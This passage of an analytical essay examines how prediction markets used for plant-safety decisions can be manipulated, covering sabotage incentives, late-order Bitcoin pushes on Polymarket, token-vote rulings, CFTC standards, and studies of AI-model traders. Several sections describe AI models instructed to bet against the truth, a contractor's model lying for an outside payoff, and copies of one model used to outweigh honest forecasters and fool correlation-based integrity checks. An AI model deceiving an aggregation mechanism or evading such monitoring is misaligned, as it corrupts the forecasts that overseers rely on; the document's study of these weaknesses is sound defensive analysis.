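A saboteur who buys YES contracts on an accident and then damages a valve expects to profit, unlike the contractor who raises the accident price to impress the committee and expects to lose money. The saboteur makes more when the contracts are cheaper, and one bought at 2 cents pays fifty times its cost if the accident happens.

Suppose a trader buys N contracts at an average price of m dollars. Interfering would raise the chance that they pay from p to q and would cost him K, including the value he puts on the risk of prison. He expects to profit if

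N × (q − m) > K.

If the price was right when he bought, m equals p. He then expects to profit only if the added chance of winning, times the $1 difference between winning and losing, times the number of contracts he could get, exceeds the cost of interfering. The table assumes a $1,000 stake.

| Price | Contracts | Gain if he forces the event, before the cost of interfering | Added chance of winning that would cover a $10,000 cost |
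|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cents | 2,000 | $1,000 | impossible |
| 10 cents | 10,000 | $9,000 | impossible |
| 2 cents | 50,000 | $49,000 | 20 points |
| 0.1 cents | 1,000,000 | $999,000 | 1 point |

Few markets have a million contracts for sale at 0.1 cents. On an LMSR with b at 100, a saboteur who started buying at 0.1 cents could make at most $691, which is little incentive. A deeper market deters price manipulation but increases the reward for manipulating the outcome. For a false alarm to cost the contractor $1 million, b had to be about 110 million. In that market, a saboteur could spend about $1 million on YES, cause the accident and collect about $250 million.

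The market gives people much less reason to prevent accidents than to cause them. Someone who buys 100,000 NO contracts at 99 cents ties up $99,000, and removing the remaining 1% risk of an accident raises his expected payout by only $1,000.

Honest traders should include the risk of sabotage in their prices, as they do the risk of a wrong ruling. The higher price would be accurate, but part of it would reflect a risk that the market created.

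### Pushing Bitcoin over the line

Dai and colleagues studied a contract whose outcome traders could change by buying or selling Bitcoin. Polymarket launched it on February 12, 2026. It pays $1 if Bitcoin's price at the end of a five-minute round is at least as high as at the start, and a new round starts every five minutes. Until August 2026, the result depended on one reading at the start of the round and one at the end, both from Chainlink, a service that combines prices from many exchanges. The price on Binance, the largest crypto exchange, is usually so near Chainlink's figure that a large order there can decide a close round.

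In the median five-minute round, traders exchanged about 105,000 contracts on Polymarket and $3.15 million of Bitcoin on Binance. The Bitcoin price typically ends a round only 0.066% from where it began, so a manipulator's burst of orders in the last few seconds can be enough to change the outcome, even if it is small compared with the whole round's Bitcoin trading.

Such bursts appeared once the contract launched. The imbalance between buying and selling on Binance in the last ten seconds, relative to the rest of the round, was 50% larger than in a period before Polymarket offered any of these short Bitcoin contracts. About a tenth of the price move in those seconds reversed within the next ten, which we would not expect if traders were reacting to news. In rounds where the contract still cost between 40 and 60 cents ten seconds before the close, the increase in the imbalance was 3.9 times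 as large as in other rounds, and a quarter of the price move reversed.

Dai and colleagues identified probably manipulated rounds by dividing the imbalance in each round's last ten seconds by the median imbalance in its earlier ten-second intervals. They labeled the top tenth, 1,613 rounds, as manipulated. In each, the final imbalance was at least 16 times the median. The measure doesn't use the contract's price or the winner. The labeled rounds occurred disproportionately at weekends and during the Asian and overnight hours, when moving Bitcoin's price takes less money.

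The next table shows how often the underdog won. Prices are from ten seconds before the close. The last column covers the period after Polymarket began settling on an average price, and its prices are from 60 seconds before the close.

| Price of the favored side | Normal rounds | Push against the favored side | Push against it, after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 41.4% | 65.4% | 23.5% |
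| 60–70% | 29.1% | 68.3% | 16.0% |
| 70–80% | 17.7% | 54.3% | 22.5% |
| 80–90% | 8.7% | 54.4% | 12.0% |
| 90–100% | 1.0% | 34.2% | 2.5% |

A side priced at 90% or more lost in 34% of the 304 cases where a push ran against it, compared with 1% of normal rounds. Buying the other side at 10 cents or less in those cases would have returned at least 3.4 times the stake on average.

Some of this gap would exist without manipulation. A large burst of selling makes a fall in price more likely whatever the sellers intend, and prices in the rounds with pushes may have been nearer 90% than 99%. The 34% therefore measures how often a large late order overturned a nearly settled result. The evidence that traders meant to overturn results comes mainly from the timing of the bursts, their reversal and their concentration in close rounds.

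The sums involved make the motive plausible. Suppose a trader buys $1.7 million of Bitcoin to push the price up, roughly the amount that Dai and colleagues report for the final ten seconds when they examine hedging. If he later sells it for 0.05% less, he loses $850. With a 34% chance of success and contracts at 2 cents, he needs about 2,600 contracts, costing $53, to break even on average before exchange fees.

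### Who gained, and whether it was hedging

Polymarket's trades are public, so Dai and colleagues could calculate each wallet's profit. They classed a wallet as a manipulator if it had traded in at least five manipulated rounds and made at least $2,000 across them. They classed a wallet as a market maker if it mostly posted offers, traded often and ended rounds with little at stake.

| Group | Wallets | Profit in manipulated rounds | Profit in normal rounds |
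|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulators | 821 | +$8.2 million | +$0.1 million |
| Market makers | 227 | −$0.6 million | +$3.1 million |
| Everyone else | 242,107 | −$7.6 million | −$3.2 million |

These figures cover eight weeks of one contract, before fees. They are weaker evidence than the Bitcoin trades, because the first group consists of wallets chosen for having won. The luckiest traders in any set of rounds would also show large profits in those rounds and roughly break even elsewhere. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that a wallet could pass their test through luck or unrelated information.

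Dai and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that hedging by market makers explains the Bitcoin orders. A market maker who has sold contracts on a rise loses money if Bitcoin goes up, so he might buy Bitcoin for protection and push up the price by accident. But when one side is almost certain to win, small moves in Bitcoin barely change the contract's value, so he has almost nothing to hedge. Pushes still overturned a third of those rounds. Market makers also built up their exposure steadily during a round, while the Bitcoin orders arrived in one burst at the end.

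The first reply does not cover close rounds, where the contract becomes more sensitive to Bitcoin's price as the end approaches, so someone who hedged late would also trade in the final seconds. In those rounds, the argument depends more on the second reply. The motive makes little difference to someone reading the contract's price, because with either motive, trading in Bitcoin could decide the outcome that the contract was supposed to forecast.

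In Dai and colleagues' model, people can lose money because of manipulation without trading with a manipulator. Bitcoin dealers who suspect that a late purchase is meant to manipulate the price raise their price by less in response. Genuine late buying then also raises the price by less, and may not bring it back above the starting level. In their worked example, an ordinary buyer pays 50 cents for a contract that, as a result, has a 47% chance of paying out.

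### Settling on an average

On August 7, 2026, Polymarket replaced single price readings with a 30-second average, which it lengthened to 60 seconds on August 14. With the 60-second average, a push in the last ten seconds moves the settlement price only a sixth as much as it would with a single reading.

The bursts mostly disappeared after the change. The extra imbalance in the last ten seconds fell from 30% in the 79 days before the change to 13% in the 79 days after August 14, and it no longer detectably moved Bitcoin's price. Pushes against a side priced at 90% or more succeeded 2.5% of the time, close to the 2.0% rate at which such sides lost in normal rounds. Dai and colleagues found little sign that manipulators had spread their orders over the whole minute instead.

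They also followed 921 wallets that met their definition of a manipulator before the change. These wallets had made $7.4 million in manipulated rounds, and they made $8,000 afterwards. The disappearance of the bursts is better evidence that averaging worked than this drop in profits, since wallets that had been lucky would also have stopped winning. But the disappearance does not settle the argument about hedging, because averaging also reduces the need to hedge in the final seconds.

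Longer contracts were safer even without averaging. Polymarket's 15-minute Bitcoin contract used the same single readings, but the late imbalance rose by only about 7%, with no detectable reversal. Over a longer period, ordinary trading is more likely to move the price too far from the starting level for one push to change the outcome.

An operator could also average other measurements. If a contract pays when the pressure in a tank is above some limit at noon, a person who can disturb the gauge for a minute can win the bet. Using the average from 11 to 12 would cut the effect of that minute to a sixtieth, although it could also hide a dangerous spike that lasted five minutes. Averaging cannot protect a contract on whether an accident happens, because a single accident settles it.

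Dai and colleagues also suggest capping positions. When the price is near zero, only a cap on the number of contracts limits a manipulator's potential winnings much, because $25,000 buys 1.25 million contracts at 2 cents each.

### When voters decide the ruling

A trader who cannot change an event may still be able to change the ruling on it. Polymarket settles disputed questions through UMA, a system in which holders of a digital token vote on the answer. Bloomberg Law's *Millions on Polymarket Decided by Anonymous Crypto Holders* (2025) describes anonymous crypto traders arguing over outcomes in an online chatroom.

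In March 2025, Polymarket had a $7 million contract on whether Donald Trump would secure a minerals agreement with Ukraine by the end of the month. It settled the contract as YES on March 25 although nobody had confirmed a deal, according to CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces backlash over resolving disputed $7 million Trump-Ukraine market*. Traders had challenged that answer, but a large holder of UMA tokens cast enough votes to sway the result, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*. *Polymarket Suffers UMA Governance Attack After Rouge Actor Becomes Top-5 Token Staker* attributes the result to a wallet with about 1.3 million tokens, one of the five largest UMA stakes.

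Polymarket admitted that the ruling was unexpected and had come too soon, but denied that it was a "market failure" that called for refunds, according to cryptonewz.pages.dev (2025). A trader who had bought NO at 95 cents because there was no deal would have been right about the facts and lost the whole stake. Many users suspected manipulation, but a vote for YES does not prove that the voter had bet on YES, and a voter could also have misread the question.

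The same condition for profit applies here, except that K is what the voter loses by voting dishonestly. Suppose a voter owns $5 million of tokens and expects a scandal to reduce their value by 2%, or $100,000. If his votes are certain to decide the ruling, he needs about 102,000 contracts at 2 cents to break even, which cost about $2,000. A voting system that is safe for small markets can therefore fail when a large market has a price near zero.

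If voters ruled that a small leak at the plant was a serious accident, anyone who later checked the market's record would wrongly believe that one had happened and would overestimate the danger at similar plants.

*Trading On A Rigged Game*, by Chakraborty and Das, analyzes a market in which the people who decide the outcome can also bet on it. Alice and Bob each receive a private clue. Alice trades first against a market scoring rule, and Bob may trade after her. Each then votes 0 or 1, and the contract pays the average of the two votes in dollars. If Bob has not traded, he votes according to his clue. Anyone who has traded casts whichever vote earns them more.

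Suppose an LMSR market with b = 100 opens at 50%. If Bob is likely enough to trade, Alice does best to move the price to 20% or 80%, depending on which way she thinks his clue points. If she chooses 20%, her bet pays more when the outcome is low, so Bob knows she will vote 0. He votes 0 as well and moves the price to zero. Alice makes $47 and Bob makes $22, which together are the most the sponsor can lose.

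Alice stops at 20% because she has to leave Bob enough profit to keep him voting with her. If she moved the price to 10%, he would make only $11 by voting with her. He could instead make $51 at her expense by voting 1, which would bring the contract's payout to 50 cents, and moving the price back to 50%.

The final price of zero forecasts the vote perfectly, but it doesn't depend on anything Bob knew. The result is better when Bob is unlikely to trade, since Alice's price then equals the average vote she expects. With an LMSR, trading may be honest only when Bob's chance of trading is low. If Alice thinks Bob's clue is equally likely to point either way, they collude whenever that chance exceeds 20%.

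The model assumes that voting costs nothing, so it describes rulings better than industrial accidents. Chakraborty and Das give the example of Augur, a prediction platform where the people who report outcomes can also bet on them. Token holders who vote on Polymarket disputes while holding Polymarket contracts have a similar conflict of interest.

### The US legal standard

Core Principle 3 of the US Commodity Exchange Act requires federally regulated exchanges to list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation." Two other core principles require them to prevent manipulation and price distortion and to protect traders from abuse, as Greenberg Traurig's *CFTC Regulatory Developments on Prediction Markets and Event Contracts* explains. An exchange can certify for itself that a contract complies, with an analysis of how the contract settles and how well it resists manipulation.

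The standard sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk. Lowenstein Sandler's *CFTC Seeks Input on Prediction Markets as Staff Signal Heightened Scrutiny* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the CFTC asked the public how it should decide whether an event contract is readily susceptible to manipulation. Its staff had just asked exchanges to talk to regulators before opening vulnerable markets, according to Bloomberg Government's *CFTC Offers First Guidance on Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026).

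In September, CFTC staff took a firmer line on "mention" contracts, which pay if a person says a certain word, attends an event or interacts with somebody. *CFTC Staff Say Mention Markets Are Presumptively Open to Manipulation* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that staff now presume these contracts are open to manipulation and expect stronger evidence before an exchange lists one. Saying a word costs a speaker almost nothing, so K is close to zero and even a small bet at 2 cents can meet the condition for profit.

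On December 4, 2026, the CFTC approved a separate test of whether certain contracts are in the public interest. The test applies only to contracts whose settlement depends on terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or unlawful conduct, according to Gayed (2026), in *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook*. A contract on sabotage at the plant would probably need this review, but one on accidents from any cause might not, although it would pay a saboteur just as well.

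An exchange argues that a contract complies with Core Principle 3 when it lists the contract, but the incentive to interfere changes afterwards. If the accident contract opens at 10 cents and falls to 0.1 cents near its last day, each dollar buys a hundred times as many contracts. An exchange that had judged sabotage unprofitable at the opening price would have to recheck that judgment using the number of contracts a trader could now buy.

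## Markets whose traders are AI models

In a market closed to everyone except a set of AI models, only those models can correct a wrong price. They can do so if some of them estimate the probability more accurately and the rest learn from those models' trades. Ten copies of one model may fail to correct it, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

### Learning from one another's trades

In January 2026, Galanis ran 1,772 markets with teams drawn from eight models, the most capable of which were Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini. Each of the three traders had £1,000 to bet against an LMSR with b at 100. They traded on whether a company would meet a profit target, and their clues were yes-or-no answers about its sales in three countries. The markets came in four levels of difficulty:

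- **Easy:** The contract pays if at least two of the answers are yes. Each trader knows one answer, and all three are yes.
- **Medium:** The contract pays only if all three are yes. The last trader's answer is no, which happens to settle the question on its own.
- **Hard:** The rule is the same, but all three answers are yes, so the last trader has to infer the other two from earlier prices.
- **Very hard:** The contract pays only if exactly two answers are yes. Each trader knows two of them. All three are yes, so the contract pays nothing.

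In the very hard version, the first trader sees two yeses, cannot tell what the third answer is, and sets the price at 50%. The second trader does the same. If the answer hidden from the last trader had been no, the second trader could have worked out that the contract would pay and raised the price to $1. The last trader should therefore conclude, from the unchanged price alone, that all three answers are yes and push the price to zero.

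Galanis called a market confidently wrong if the correct outcome's final price was below 10 cents. The table also shows how often extreme final prices (below 10 cents or above 90) pointed to the wrong outcome.

| Difficulty | Median price of correct outcome, January | Markets confidently wrong, January | Extreme prices that were wrong, January | Extreme prices that were wrong, April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
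| Easy | almost $1 | 5.8% | 7.8% | 0% |
| Medium | almost $1 | 15.2% | 18.0% | 0% |
| Hard | 73 cents | 26.4% | 37.5% | 26.7% |
| Very hard | 50 cents | 30.3% | 61.8% | 38.5% |
| All | 91 cents | 19.3% | 27.6% | 10.5% |

In January, extreme prices pointed to the wrong outcome 27.6% of the time, whereas accurate probabilities would have done so less than 10% of the time. The median market seemed to perform reasonably well, but in the very hard markets extreme prices were wrong more than half the time.

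Each team as a whole had the information to recognise these errors, but no trader put it together. Lack of money does not explain the errors. If the price of a contract that was going to pay had fallen to 0.002%, any trader with £69 left could have raised it to 50% and made about £1,000. Teams that scored higher on a general index of AI ability had fewer disastrous markets, though their median market was no better.

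The April column comes from another 576 markets, in which Galanis used GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models got every medium market right and were never confidently wrong in the easy ones. In the very hard markets they found the answer no more often than the January models had (16.7% against 18.7%), but 66% of their markets ended near 50 cents. Such a price is safer than a confident wrong one if the committee knows it means "no idea," though on an accident contract it would still set off a false alarm.

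Galanis also started markets at 30, 50 or 70 cents to test whether a displaced price would mislead the traders. On average it had no detectable effect, but the experiment could not have detected a moderate one. In the very hard markets, the worst fifth of results were worse when the price had started closer to the truth, and erratic trading is the most plausible explanation. The displacement was also small. Moving a price from 50 to 70 cents changes the log-odds by 0.85, compared with 2.31 for the contractor's false alarm, and a trader could undo it for £34. The traders also never had to distinguish a 0.1% risk from a 1% risk, because the clues always settled the question.

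Letting the traders post public comments did not help. Their private notes averaged 84 words and their public comments 40, and the traders often withheld their clues or lied about them. An operator who wants models to share warnings may get fewer by making them compete.

### Ten copies of one model

Begin and colleagues tested whether having more traders makes up for each trader's weaknesses. Their traders were copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and the questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Each question had one right and one wrong answer. The copies traded in random order for three rounds and carried their winnings from one question to the next.

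The copies mostly failed on the same questions. The correlation between two copies' errors was 0.70, where 0 would mean independent errors and 1 identical ones. If n forecasters have errors with correlation ρ, the effective number of forecasters is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Ten copies are therefore equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Adding more copies hardly helps, because the equivalent number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is also about 1.4. Markets of 5 to 40 copies favored the right answer on 66% to 70% of questions, while one copy alone was right on 70%.

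Begin and colleagues trace much of the correlation to preference optimization, a training stage that teaches a model to favor the kinds of answers raters prefer. In a model with 70 billion parameters, this stage raised accuracy from 68% to 78%, but it also raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.75, so adding more copies to a crowd helped less.

Diversity helps somewhat. The correlation between different models of similar size was 0.40, so ten such models would be equivalent to 2.2 independent forecasters, and adding more would never raise that above about 2.5. Giving ten copies of one model different roles, such as skeptic or domain expert, cut their correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without reducing accuracy. Adding different amounts of randomness to the copies' answers cut it about as much but lowered accuracy by 4.4 points. Giving copies different information may be more useful than giving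 them different roles. Ten copies that each read a different inspection report could cover the whole plant, provided they can combine what they find better than Galanis's traders did in the harder markets.

These figures may overstate the problem for ordinary questions, since TruthfulQA concentrates on mistakes that models are likely to share. The measure is unsuitable for rare events because it counts each forecaster only as right or wrong on each question. Forecasters who all call an accident unlikely are all wrong whenever one happens and right otherwise, so their errors have a correlation of 1 even if their estimates are excellent and independent. An operator would have to compare the models' log-odds with a better estimate of each risk, but such an estimate seldom exists for rare events.

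Shared inputs also cause shared errors. Wang and Saxena point out that builders of AI trading agents copy a few published designs, which use the same models and news feeds (*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, 2026). In their simulated financial market, one fake headline caused a crash in every run with 400 agents. None of the 15 academic designs they reviewed both tracked where a report came from and checked it against other sources. The contractor might therefore not need to trade, because a false report of a cracked valve, placed where every copy reads it, would lead the copies to raise the price with their own money.

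### Adversaries in markets and debates

Begin and colleagues then told some of the ten traders to work out the right answer and bet against it. For comparison, they had the same model debate the questions, with some debaters arguing for the answer they thought was wrong.

| Adversaries among the ten | Market accuracy | Debate accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.6% | 74.0% |
| 5 | 59.2% | 67.3% |
| 8 | 58.8% | 50.0% |
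| 9 | 59.6% | 44.0% |

Debate did better than the market when most participants were honest, but worse when most were not. The market was almost as accurate with nine adversaries as with five. One likely reason is that adversaries who bet on wrong answers lost money and had less to bet on later questions. Another is that adversaries who were mistaken about the right answer bet on it by accident.

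In another test, a program cancelled an adversary's bet whenever the price of the right answer was above 65%. Accuracy rose from 55% to 77% with eight adversaries and from 58% to 75% with nine. Begin and colleagues describe this as adversaries deterring themselves, since they declined about 45% of their trades when honest traders strongly agreed.

The accuracy figures are suspiciously high, because they exceed the 70% that one honest copy achieved alone. The design probably explains this. The program knew the right answer, which a real adversary would not, and it cancelled adversaries' bets mainly when the honest traders had already found that answer and the bets would have done harm. When the honest traders shared a misconception, the adversaries usually shared it too and bet against it. The program let those bets through, and they pushed the price towards the truth.

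Overconfidence inflates the result further, which is why Begin and colleagues call it an upper bound. Their traders stated confidence of 90% to 100% regardless of how often they were right, and each spent a share of its wealth equal to its confidence minus the price. At a price of 50%, a trader with $100 and 95% confidence spends $45 and raises the price to 68%. That trade is enough to keep every adversary that follows the rule from trading. A trader that stated 70%, close to its real accuracy, would spend $20 and raise the price to only 59%. It would take three such traders in a row to push the price past 65%, and adversaries could trade in between.

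The same protection would also preserve a mistaken consensus. Suppose nine copies have overlooked the cracked valve and put the risk of an accident at 0.1%, while a tenth trader, a different model, has noticed it and puts the risk at 5%. If the tenth trader also refuses to bet against a strong consensus, the price stays at 0.1%. If it makes a Kelly bet with a tenth of the wealth, the price rises only to 0.59%, and the committee does nothing.

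If the operator counted the nine copies as 1.4 forecasters, their effective number, the average would be 2.2%, and the committee would buy the precautions. But the adjustment would give the tenth trader the same weight if it belonged to the contractor. The operator has to decide whether a lone dissenter is more likely to be the engineer or the contractor, and the correlation among the other nine does not help answer that.

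### Paying models to tell the truth

A wagering mechanism avoids some of these problems, because no model has to trade against a price. Under the rule that Luo and colleagues propose, a model that wagers w receives

w × (s − b − cw),

where s is its own score, b is the baseline set by the other models, and c sets the size of the charge on wagers. Honest reporting pays best under any strictly proper score, even if models revise their beliefs after seeing one another's reports. The older design could not guarantee this.

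If a model's expected advantage over the baseline is A and it wagers w, its average payout is wA − cw², where c sets the size of the penalty on larger wagers. The average payout is largest when w is A/(2c). In tests on question answering and an artificial forecasting task, weighting predictions by these wagers worked about as well as methods that need central access to every model's internal data.

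Models can express confidence through the size of their bets, even with imaginary money. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025), three models bet a fictional currency on whether other models would answer math questions correctly. Bets of at least 40,000 coins were right 168 times out of 170, while bets of 1,000 or less were right 74% of the time. This is good evidence that larger bets are more likely to be right, but the sample is too small to distinguish 99% accuracy from 99.9%, since two errors in 170 are compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 4%.

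Any payment from outside the mechanism breaks the guarantee. Suppose the mechanism uses the Brier score, and the contractor would gain B dollars if the combined forecast rose from 0 to 1, with smaller rises paying in proportion. If his model overstates the probability by d, it loses wd² on average. The combined forecast rises by wd/W, where W is the total of all wagers, which is worth Bwd/W to him. His best overstatement is

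d = B/(2W).

This is above zero for any positive B, so even a small bribe makes lying worthwhile. Larger honest wagers would reduce the size of the lie, but honest models have little reason to wager when they agree. If ten models all assign a probability of 0.1%, none has an expected advantage over the others, so the best wager for each is zero.

Suppose c is 0.005 per dollar, so that a model wagers $100 for each point of expected gain in score. Nine honest models assign the event a probability of 0.1%, while the contractor's model reports 2% and wagers $1. Even if the honest models account for this report in advance, their expected advantage is at most 0.00036 points, so each wagers no more than 3.6 cents. The combined forecast is then at least 1.5%, and the false alarm costs the contractor about half a cent on average.

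The Brier score is a large part of the problem because it hardly distinguishes 2% from 0.1%. Under the logarithmic score, the honest models' possible advantage would be about 45 times as large, and they would wager correspondingly more. The truthfulness theorem allows that score, but Luo and colleagues' limit on the sponsor's loss requires a score with a fixed range, so the operator would have to refuse reports very close to zero or one.

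### Market making as a way to oversee AI

Some researchers hope that markets could help people check answers from models with more knowledge than they have. Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tested a version with two copies of the same model. One copy, the market maker, gives a claim, its reasoning and a probability. The other, the trader, tries to write the argument that will move that probability furthest. The market maker then gives a new probability. They repeat this exchange until the market maker's last three probabilities are within 20 percentage points of one another or it has given ten probabilities.

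Gho and colleagues compared the final answers with the market maker's first answers on five sets of questions about facts, ethics and common sense. Average accuracy rose by 6 to 10 points for the Qwen models, while the change for the GPT and Llama models ranged from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 5. Individual results varied more. One Qwen model gained 20 points on questions about justice, and a Llama model lost 3.5 on questions about everyday morality. They also report accuracy up to 8% higher than with debate.

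The procedure involves no betting, despite its name. The trader is told to move the probability whatever the truth, and it never holds a contract that pays when it is right, so its instructions resemble those of a price manipulator. The safeguard is the market maker's ability to recognize bad arguments, but the market maker is a copy of the same model and may miss the same flaws. Gho and colleagues assumed that both copies took part in good faith and did not test deceptive copies.

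The procedure is also poorly suited to small probabilities. From 0.1%, the trader can lower the estimate by at most 0.1 percentage points but can raise it by almost 100, so its best strategy will nearly always be to argue that there will be an accident. The stopping rule would treat estimates of 0.1%, 1% and 15% as agreeing. Measuring both the trader's success and the agreement between estimates in log-odds would fix these two faults, but not the shared blind spots.

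### AI crowds and human markets

*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) compared AI forecasts with prices on Manifold. Fifteen models, from small open ones to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, gave probabilities on 254 questions without searching the web. Since the models may have seen the answers to older questions in training, Douven separated 94 questions that settled after every model's training had ended.

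On the 208 questions in the main set, the models' average forecast had a Brier score of 0.266. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time would score 0.25. The market price in August 2025, when the most recent model's training ended, scored 0.132. Each model's score was 1.6 to 2.6 times that of the market price at the end of its own training. On the 94 newer questions, the models' average forecast scored 0.313.

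These results are consistent with the 2024 experiment in which 12 models rivaled a human crowd. Douven points out that the people in that experiment each gave forecasts at a single point in time, whereas Manifold's traders bet repeatedly and react to news and to one another. The models in Douven's study could do none of this. Models that search the web and trade might do better, so the comparison is stronger evidence for the value of an active market than for a fixed limit on AI forecasting.

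Averaging log-odds did worse than plain averaging on the newer questions, the reverse of the usual finding. Overconfidence is a likely reason, because a mistaken forecast of 0.1% shifts the average much more on the log-odds scale. Douven lowered the Brier score to 0.241 by training a program on past questions to weight the models. The program favored models whose errors differed from the others' over the most accurate ones, and nine of the fifteen weights were negative. The contractor could therefore raise the combined forecast by having a negatively weighted model report a lower risk.

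None of this shows how AI crowds perform near zero or one. Douven did not report results by probability, and about half of the events happened, so few can have looked like rare disasters beforehand. The study's scores also reveal little about extremes. One of its simplest formulas subtracts Claude Haiku's probability from Gemini Pro's and converts the difference into a new probability with the logistic function. This formula can only produce probabilities between 27% and 73%, but its Brier score on the newer questions was 0.243, almost as good as the best method's.

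Other studies looked at the extremes more directly, but their results conflict. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), OpenAI's o3 was almost always right when its forecast was below 10% or above 90%, while a weaker model was much less reliable in those ranges. All the models examined were better calibrated than market prices. But *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* cites tests on 300 Kalshi questions in which leading models were systematically overconfident and mostly forecast worse than the base rate, the overall frequency of such events. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) introduces a calibration benchmark of Kalshi questions that settled after the models' training, so the models could not have remembered the answers. A model could do well on all of these tests without distinguishing a 0.1% chance from a 1% chance, because both fall in the same 10-point band.

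### One operator with many copies

Apart from the computing, running a hundred copies of a model costs little more than running one. Where influence depends on wealth, copies give their owner no extra influence if the owner's total budget is fixed, and the same is true of extra accounts in a Kelly market. The danger comes from rules that base influence on the number of traders, because an owner can then gain influence by adding copies.

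Suppose ten honest models put a plant's accident risk at 0.1% and the operator publishes the plain average. One added copy that reports 100% raises the average to 9.2%. If the honest models report 1.1% instead, the plant's owner can bring the average below 1% by adding two copies that report zero. The median is safer because either manipulator would need ten copies to match the honest models, but ten copies cost little. A debate in which every participant gets an equal turn has the same weakness. In Begin and colleagues' experiment, its accuracy fell to 44% when nine of the ten participants were adversaries.

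Luo and colleagues' mechanism weights reports by the money wagered on them rather than by the number of models, but a contractor with two copies can still exploit it. Suppose c is still 0.005 and the honest models agree on 0.1% and wager nothing. The contractor's first copy wagers $1 and reports that an accident is certain. His second wagers $100 and reports 0.1%. The second copy is scored against a baseline made up entirely of the first copy's terrible prediction, so it gains about $50 on average while the first loses $1. The combined forecast is 1.1%, which triggers the purchase of the precautions, and the contractor makes about $49 from the sponsor. The theorem does not rule this out, because it covers only participants who each control a single report. The trick would stop working once the honest models learned to expect the bad prediction and wagered against it.

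Operators might try to detect copies by their correlated errors. Begin and colleagues suggest that platforms monitor the effective number of forecasters as a sign of a market's integrity. This would reveal a crowd of honest copies, but adding adversaries raises the number. In Begin and colleagues' experiments, the correlation was 0.70 between two honest traders, 0.34 between two adversaries and −0.33 between an honest trader and an adversary. With five of each, the average correlation is about 0.05, so the ten traders appear to be worth 7 independent forecasters, compared with 1.4 for ten honest traders. The market's accuracy with that mixture was only 59%.

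Methods for reducing shared errors can also make copies of a model look like independent traders. An owner can give the copies different roles or add randomness to their answers, and a program that favors independent errors, like Douven's, might then give them more weight. Begin and colleagues also suggest requiring traders to disclose which model they run. Disclosure would show that ten accounts use the same model, but not that one person controls ten accounts using different models. To limit that person's influence, the operator has to identify the owners and give each a single budget, however many models they run.

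## Bets that count only if an unlikely event happens

A conditional contract settles only if a second event, its condition, happens. Otherwise, the platform cancels every trade and refunds the money. Suppose the plant has a main safety valve and a backup, and the committee wants to know whether the backup would be enough. It could open a market on "if the main valve fails, there will be a serious accident." If the main valve has a 0.1% chance of failing this year, the market will almost certainly end in refunds.

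Let q be the probability of the condition, p the true probability of an accident if the main valve fails, and r the false price. A manipulator who moves an accurate price to r loses nothing when the condition fails, and loses the usual b × KL(p, r) on average when it happens. The overall average loss is therefore

q × b × KL(p, r).

Suppose the backup is nearly useless, so that p is 90%, and the plant's owner pushes the price down to 10% on an LMSR with b = 100. A corrector has to put up $219.72 to move the price back to 90%, however unlikely the condition is.

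| Chance that the main valve fails | Owner's average loss | Corrector's average return | Time for a 4% savings account to earn as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | $175.78 | 80% | 20 years |
| 10% | $17.58 | 8% | 2 years |
| 1% | $1.76 | 0.8% | 73 days |
| 0.1% | $0.18 | 0.08% | 7 days |

In the last row, the owner hides a huge danger for less than 67 cents, the average amount an ordinary false alarm costs the contractor, even though neither 10% nor 90% is an extreme price. A conditional price in the middle of the range can therefore be as easy to distort as an ordinary price near zero.

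A commenter on Dynomight's essay *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* proposes that traders pay for conditional contracts with contracts on the condition instead of dollars. A contract that pays $1 if the main valve fails is worth 0.1 cents, so the corrector could pay with about 220 of them, worth 22 cents, and expect to gain 18 cents. This frees the locked-up money, but 18 cents is still too little to pay for an inspection.

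Price steps cause another problem if the committee calculates the conditional probability from two ordinary contracts, dividing the price of "the valve fails and there is an accident" by the price of "the valve fails." The first price should be 0.09 cents if the backup is nearly useless and 0.01 cents if it usually works, but a platform with price steps of 0.1 cents cannot show the difference.

### Choosing an action by comparing prices

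A decision market uses conditional contracts to choose an action. The operator opens one market for each possible action, takes the action whose price looks best, and refunds the trades in the other markets. Robin Hanson proposed the idea in 1999 and later called its use in government "futarchy."

*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows how such a market can reward a lie even when no trader cares which decision is made. A company will invest in either solar or wind energy, whichever looks more likely to make a profit. The market gives solar a 2/3 chance and wind a 2/5 chance. The last expert to trade agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only 1/3. If she reports this honestly, the company chooses wind, and she earns nothing because she did not improve the wind forecast. If she reports 1/3 for solar but claims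 that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar. Under the quadratic scoring rule, she then expects to earn 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar forecast. She loses no points for lying about wind, because the company doesn't invest in it and nobody sees whether it would have made a profit.

The contractor can use the same refund. Suppose the committee asks for the risk of an accident "if we do not buy the precautions," and will buy them if the price passes 1%. The true risk is 0.1%. He raises the price to just over 1%, the committee buys the precautions, and he gets his money back because the condition wasn't met. On an ordinary contract, he would probably have lost his 90 cents. Because the false price leads the committee to buy the precautions, no outcome can show that the price was wrong.

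The owner has no such protection if she pushes the same price down, because the committee then goes without the precautions and the contract counts. But she can manipulate the price for the other option instead. Suppose the committee runs a market on each option, and the true risk is 1.1% without the precautions and practically zero with them. If she raises the price in the market with precautions to 0.2%, they seem to remove only 0.9 percentage points of risk, worth $9 million. The committee then declines to spend $10 million on them, and she gets her refund.

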